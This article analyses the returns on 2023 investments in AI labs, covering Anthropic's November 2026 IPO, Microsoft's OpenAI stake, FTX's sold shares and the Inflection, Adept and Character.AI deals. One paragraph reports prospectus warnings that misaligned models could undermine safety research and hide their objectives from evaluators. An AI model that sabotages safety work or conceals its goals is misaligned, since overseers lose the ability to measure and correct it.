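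Outsiders could do little if Anthropic failed that test. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and in a listed company they must hold 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The law also requires a regular statement on how the company has pursued its purpose. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* lists five goals, the first of which is that the technical problems of AI safety are solved. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that Anthropic's disclosures describe effort rather than results. He also points out that the prospectus covers harm to other people only where it might harm Anthropic too.

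In its IPO prospectus, Anthropic acknowledges a conflict between safety and growth. It says its success depends on having the best models, and that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Companies list every conceivable danger in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not a forecast. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to bear real costs for safety, to sound like a normal company.

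Anthropic could afford those costs more easily than in 2023. It had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026 (Fried, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*). But it had promised to spend $637 billion on computing, almost five times as much. It has to earn or raise the difference, which gives it a reason to use chips to serve customers.

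More spending may also buy less safety than it appears to. Anthropic's models now do a growing part of its safety research, and the company warns in the prospectus that misaligned models "could undermine that work". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports a further warning that Anthropic may become worse at measuring its models' alignment because they have become better at hiding their objectives. The computing that a misaligned model uses for safety research would still count as safety spending.

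## What became of the 2023 investments by December 2026

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each. Investors in its May 2023 round had paid the equivalent of $1.12 a share. Few other 2023 investments did nearly as well, and several of the challengers returned little more than their investors had put in.

### Microsoft's stake in OpenAI

In October 2025 OpenAI recapitalised, replacing investors' capped claims on its profits with shares whose value is not capped. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent of the for-profit company, worth about $135 billion. Without the shares sold in recent funding rounds, Microsoft's stake would have been 32.5 per cent.

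On paper, Microsoft's stake was worth 10.4 times the $13 billion it had invested. That was already more than the most Microsoft could have earned under the 2023 agreement, $92 billion, or $110 billion after the first yearly increase. The figures are not directly comparable, because the old limit applied to cash that OpenAI would have paid out of its profits over many years. Microsoft would have been among the first to be paid. It gave up that priority for ordinary ownership, which is worth more if OpenAI succeeds and less if it struggles.

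Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. In return, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services and extended Microsoft's rights to its models and products to 2032. In 2026 the companies made that licence non-exclusive and allowed OpenAI to sell its products on any cloud. Microsoft still receives a share of OpenAI's revenue, and GeekWire cites a report that these payments are capped at $38 billion. If OpenAI pays the full amount, Microsoft will receive almost three times its investment without selling any shares.

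OpenAI's value has since risen to $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. Microsoft's percentage must have fallen, because OpenAI also raised $122 billion earlier in 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If Microsoft bought nothing in either round and OpenAI issued no other shares, its stake is now

27% × (1 − 122/852) × (1 − 11/1,250) ≈ 23 per cent,

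worth about $290 billion, or 22 times the $13 billion. Nobody can separate the return on the $10 billion of January 2023, since Microsoft exchanged its claims from all three investments for a single holding.

It is less clear that OpenAI's nonprofit gained. It received about 26 per cent, worth some $130 billion at the time. Under the 2023 agreement it would have received everything left after OpenAI had paid the other holders about $269 billion. If T is the total OpenAI ever pays out, the two arrangements give the nonprofit the same amount when

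T − $269 billion = 0.26 × T, which makes T about $363 billion.

The old terms would have paid the nonprofit more than the new shares only above that total. The yearly increases in the caps would have raised the threshold, to about $727 billion if they had doubled every cap. Investors who value OpenAI at $1.25 trillion evidently expect it to earn more than that, so the nonprofit may have given up a great deal. But the Japanese investor SoftBank had made part of its 2025 investment conditional on a restructuring, and OpenAI might have grown more slowly with the caps in place.

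### The return on a share bought in May 2023

Spark Capital and the other investors in Anthropic's Series C paid $11.23 a share, at a post-money valuation of $4.55 billion. These figures come from Forge's *Anthropic stock*, a page run by a marketplace for private companies' shares. In September 2026 Anthropic turned each share into ten, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026). At the offering price, a Series C investor therefore had

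$83 ÷ ($11.23 ÷ 10) ≈ 74 times the original money

after three and a half years. The share price has moved a lot since. It closed its first week at $88.91, and Fortune reported that by 4 December it was about 45 per cent above the offering price, which would make the return about 107 times.

The price per share is the right figure for calculating a Series C investor's return because it accounts for dilution. Anthropic sold new shares in every later round, so by the offering it had about four and a half times as many shares. An investor who owned 1 per cent of the company after the Series C owned about 0.22 per cent by then. Dividing Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation by its $4.55 billion Series C valuation ignores this dilution and gives a return of 330 times, which is far too high.

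*How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026) relays TechCrunch's finding that investors in the March 2025 round made about 15 times their money. The method used here gives a similar figure, 14.8 times, based on Forge's price of $56.09 for that round.

### Why Amazon's and Google's later money has to be separated

Amazon and Google own much more of Anthropic than any venture fund does. The ownership figures in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) come from the final prospectus.

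| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's issued stock | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| Value at $83 a share | $161 billion | $147 billion |
| Extra value if its remaining notes convert | $128 billion | – |
| Paid in before the offering | About $18 billion | About $23 billion |
| Paid in at the offering | – | About $10 billion |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reported slightly higher percentages because it used a preliminary filing that assumed a price of $74 a share, at which Google's $10 billion would have bought more shares. Multiplying the percentages by the $1.5 trillion valuation would not give the value of each stake, because the percentages count only issued stock, while the valuation includes shares not yet issued, such as those Amazon would receive for its notes. Amazon can convert the notes only while its stake is at or below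 12 per cent of Anthropic.

Google's holding is worth about 4.5 times what it has paid in. That multiple is a poor measure of its 2023 decision, because most of the money came later. In April 2026 alone, Google committed up to $40 billion more, including $10 billion immediately, according to *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026). The return on a dollar depends almost entirely on when the investor paid it. The table uses Forge's prices, adjusted for the share split.

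| Purchase | Price per share | Value of $1 at the offering |
|---|---|---|
| Series C, May 2023 | $1.12 | $74 |
| Google's round, October 2023 | $3.00 | $28 |
| Series E, March 2025 | $5.61 | $15 |
| Series G, February 2026 | $25.91 | $3.20 |
| Series H, May 2026 | $58.90 | $1.40 |
| Public offering, November 2026 | $83.00 | $1 |

Google had invested $550 million by the time it made its October 2023 deal. Suppose all of that bought shares at $11.23, the price in both of the rounds it had joined, and that Google supplied the whole $1.05 billion that Forge dates to October. Adjusted for the split, it then bought

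($550 million ÷ $1.123) + ($1.05 billion ÷ $3.00) ≈ 840 million shares.

These shares would be worth about $70 billion at the offering price, or 44 times the amount invested. On these assumptions, about 5 per cent of Google's total investment bought nearly half of its stake.

Amazon's first $4 billion is harder to trace because it went into convertible notes. Forge lists four blocks of shares at $20.93, in rounds where other buyers paid between $56.09 and $589.01. The blocks total $4.25 billion, close to what Amazon lent in 2023 and early 2024 plus some interest. Amazon may have received these shares for its first notes, though Forge does not name the holder of each block. If so, that money has grown about 40-fold.

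Venture funds' totals also mix early and late money. Sound Ventures took part in Anthropic's Series C, but its total investment of $435 million grew only about 16-fold, to about $7 billion (John, 2026, *Sound Ventures turned $435 million into a $7 billion Anthropic stake*). It must therefore have invested most of the money in later rounds.

Almost all of these gains are on paper. Amazon and Google have already reported much of theirs as profit. Amazon recorded $62.9 billion on its private investments in the first nine months of 2026, mostly from Anthropic. But neither company could sell its stake quickly without pushing the price down.

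### FTX's lost fortune

FTX paid the same price per share for its Anthropic stake as the Series C investors. It bought 44.5 million shares for $500 million (Huxiu, *史上最遗憾一笔投资*, 2026), or $11.23 each. Its bankruptcy estate sold them all in 2024. In March the estate agreed to sell 29.5 million for $884 million to 24 buyers, led by an Abu Dhabi investment company that took $500 million worth (The Block, *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*). It later sold the other 15 million for $452 million (Patrick, *FTX sells remaining Anthropic shares for $452m*).

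The estate received $1.34 billion, or 2.7 times what FTX had paid. At the offering price the same shares would have been worth

44.5 million × 10 × $83 ≈ $37 billion.

Some published estimates are much higher. EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) applies the estate's 2024 stake of 7.84 per cent to a $1.5 trillion valuation without accounting for later dilution.

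The FTX estate sold its Anthropic shares for $30 each, the same price Google had paid in October 2023 and new investors were paying Anthropic in March 2024. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, calls these "firesale prices". But the estate also had a duty to repay FTX's customers, and keeping their money in a single unlisted company would have been risky. All the buyers together spent $1.34 billion on the shares, a sum Grigera Naón wrongly attributes to the trading firm Jane Street alone. Jane Street paid about $100 million in March 2024 for shares that would have been worth $2.7 billion at the offering.

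### Inflection, Adept and Character.AI

Three of the 2023 challengers stopped competing within 17 months of raising their money. In each case, a large technology company paid to license the lab's technology and hired its founders and some or most of its staff. The lab used the fee to pay its investors and continued as a smaller business. The large company got most of what it wanted from an acquisition without buying the lab, which made a merger review less likely, though Britain still reviewed the Inflection deal.

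| Lab | Hired by | Reported payment | Raised before the deal | Reported result for investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft, March 2024 | $650 million | $1.525 billion | 1.1 to 1.5 times their money |
| Adept | Amazon, June 2024 | $330 million | $414 million | Roughly their money back |
| Character.AI | Google, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | $193 million | About 2.5 times the March 2023 price |

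The companies did not publish figures for these payments. The figures here come from reports in *The Information* (Inflection), *Semafor* (Adept) and the *Wall Street Journal* (Character.AI).

Inflection's investors were said to be getting 1.5 times their money on the first $225 million and 1.1 times on the $1.3 billion round, about $1.77 billion in total. Microsoft's fee would have covered little more than a third of that. Inflection presumably also returned money it had not spent, and some of the $1.3 billion had been cloud credits that it may never have used. Microsoft was also one of the investors, so part of its fee may have come back to it.

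Mistral's founders told investors in 2023 that the few people able to build large models were the scarce resource, and these deals support that claim. Inflection had a very large cluster on order and Character.AI had millions of users, but Microsoft and Google mainly wanted their researchers. This demand for researchers protected the investors from heavy losses, since a lab that failed as a business could still sell access to its team. It also meant that the investors' money had partly paid for recruiting staff for three companies already among the largest in the industry.

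### The challengers that stayed independent for longer

Mistral has been the best investment among the European labs. A round led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML in September 2025 valued it at €11.7 billion, 49 times its valuation in the first round. The rounds in between reduced the first investors' percentage by perhaps two fifths, so their return was around 30 times their investment. Mistral was still building large models in October 2026, when it released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters.

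Cohere raised money in August 2025 at a valuation of $6.8 billion, about three times its 2023 level before dilution. It sells models to businesses and governments that want to keep their data on their own machines, and doesn't try to match the largest labs. In 2024, Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build large language models and turned to software that helps companies and public bodies use AI. 01.AI gave up training its largest models by early 2025 and began selling services based on models from DeepSeek, another Chinese lab.

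xAI raised far more than the others and built some of the world's largest clusters. Musk merged it with his social network X in 2025, and his rocket company SpaceX bought the combined business in February 2026 in a deal that valued it at $250 billion. SpaceX is now worth more than Anthropic, but its rockets and satellites account for much of that, so its share price is a poor guide to what the AI lab is worth. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, SpaceX's own share filing revealed that Anthropic was renting computing from xAI for a reported $1.25 billion a month. A company founded to compete with the leading labs now earns about $15 billion a year from one of them.

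### Judging the bets without hindsight

Anthropic's success makes the investors of 2023 look wiser than they were. A fund that had put equal sums into Anthropic, Inflection, Adept and Character.AI in the first half of that year would have made about 20 times its money, but about 1.5 times without Anthropic. Spark Capital, which backed both Anthropic and Adept that spring, made 74 times its money on paper from Anthropic and roughly broke even on Adept.

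Inflection's investors had also accepted the argument that more computing makes better models. They gave the company nearly three times as much as Anthropic raised in May 2023, and it ordered more chips than almost anyone. More computing did make better models, but investors could not use that to predict which lab would turn them into a business. Nolan attributes Anthropic's recent growth partly to Claude Code, a programming tool launched in 2025. In its 2023 pitch, Anthropic had described assistants that answer emails and do research.

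The prices investors paid show how uncertain they were. In May 2023 Anthropic's share price was the same as FTX had paid before ChatGPT's release. According to *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026), the venture firm Bessemer warned in an April 2024 memo that it could lose some or all of its money if Anthropic missed its targets. Its stake was worth about $10 billion at the IPO. Faisal writes that even in March 2025 the investment seemed eccentric to one fund's backers, because Anthropic was behind OpenAI, and DeepSeek had just released a strong model that anyone could download.

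Buying the Series C could still have been a sound decision. An investor who stood to make 74 times their money needed only a 1.4 per cent chance of doing so to break even on average. But nobody could have known in 2023 that the possible return was so large, and a fund that paid the same price hoping for a $100 billion company would have needed a much higher chance of success. The investment's success is weak evidence of how good the odds were at the time.

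### Were the leaders out of reach?

Anthropic predicted in its pitch deck that nobody would catch the leaders of 2025/26. This can't be fully tested yet because the later cycles have only just begun. As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All three were building large models before 2023, and none of the nine challengers that raised over $100 million that year has matched them.

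At least five of the nine labs have stopped trying to build leading models. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI lost their founders to larger companies, while Aleph Alpha and 01.AI changed their businesses. The cost of training was a large part of the reason, as Anthropic's argument implied. Mistral, Cohere and xAI show that a lab behind the leaders can survive, and even reward its investors, by selling something other than the best model or by having a wealthy owner.

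No lab has built a decisive lead, however. Anthropic trailed OpenAI in early 2025 and then overtook it in revenue. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI again in the third quarter of 2026, when customers disliked several of its models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. If being ahead helped a lab stay ahead as much as the pitch deck suggested, the order of the top labs should have become more stable by now.

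Chinese labs are the clearest evidence against the prediction. Their best open-weight models are only some months behind the leaders' public models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot and DeepSeek both started in 2023, so neither had the head start that was supposed to matter. Following the leaders was cheaper because they could learn from published research and from the leaders' products.

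Chinese labs are still a few months behind, and none has taken the lead. The true lag is probably longer, because the comparison covers only publicly available models and the leading labs have stronger ones they have not released. A lag of a few months also means a larger gap in capability than it did in 2023, because progress is faster.

Anthropic's claim that sales would pay for the next model has become much more plausible since 2023. Dina reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic earned $1.72 for every dollar it spent on computing, up from 68 cents a year earlier. Mistral and Cohere have far less revenue to spend on training. But Anthropic still raised about $118 billion from investors in its November offering, including $26 billion from Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies, most of which sell it computing or chips.
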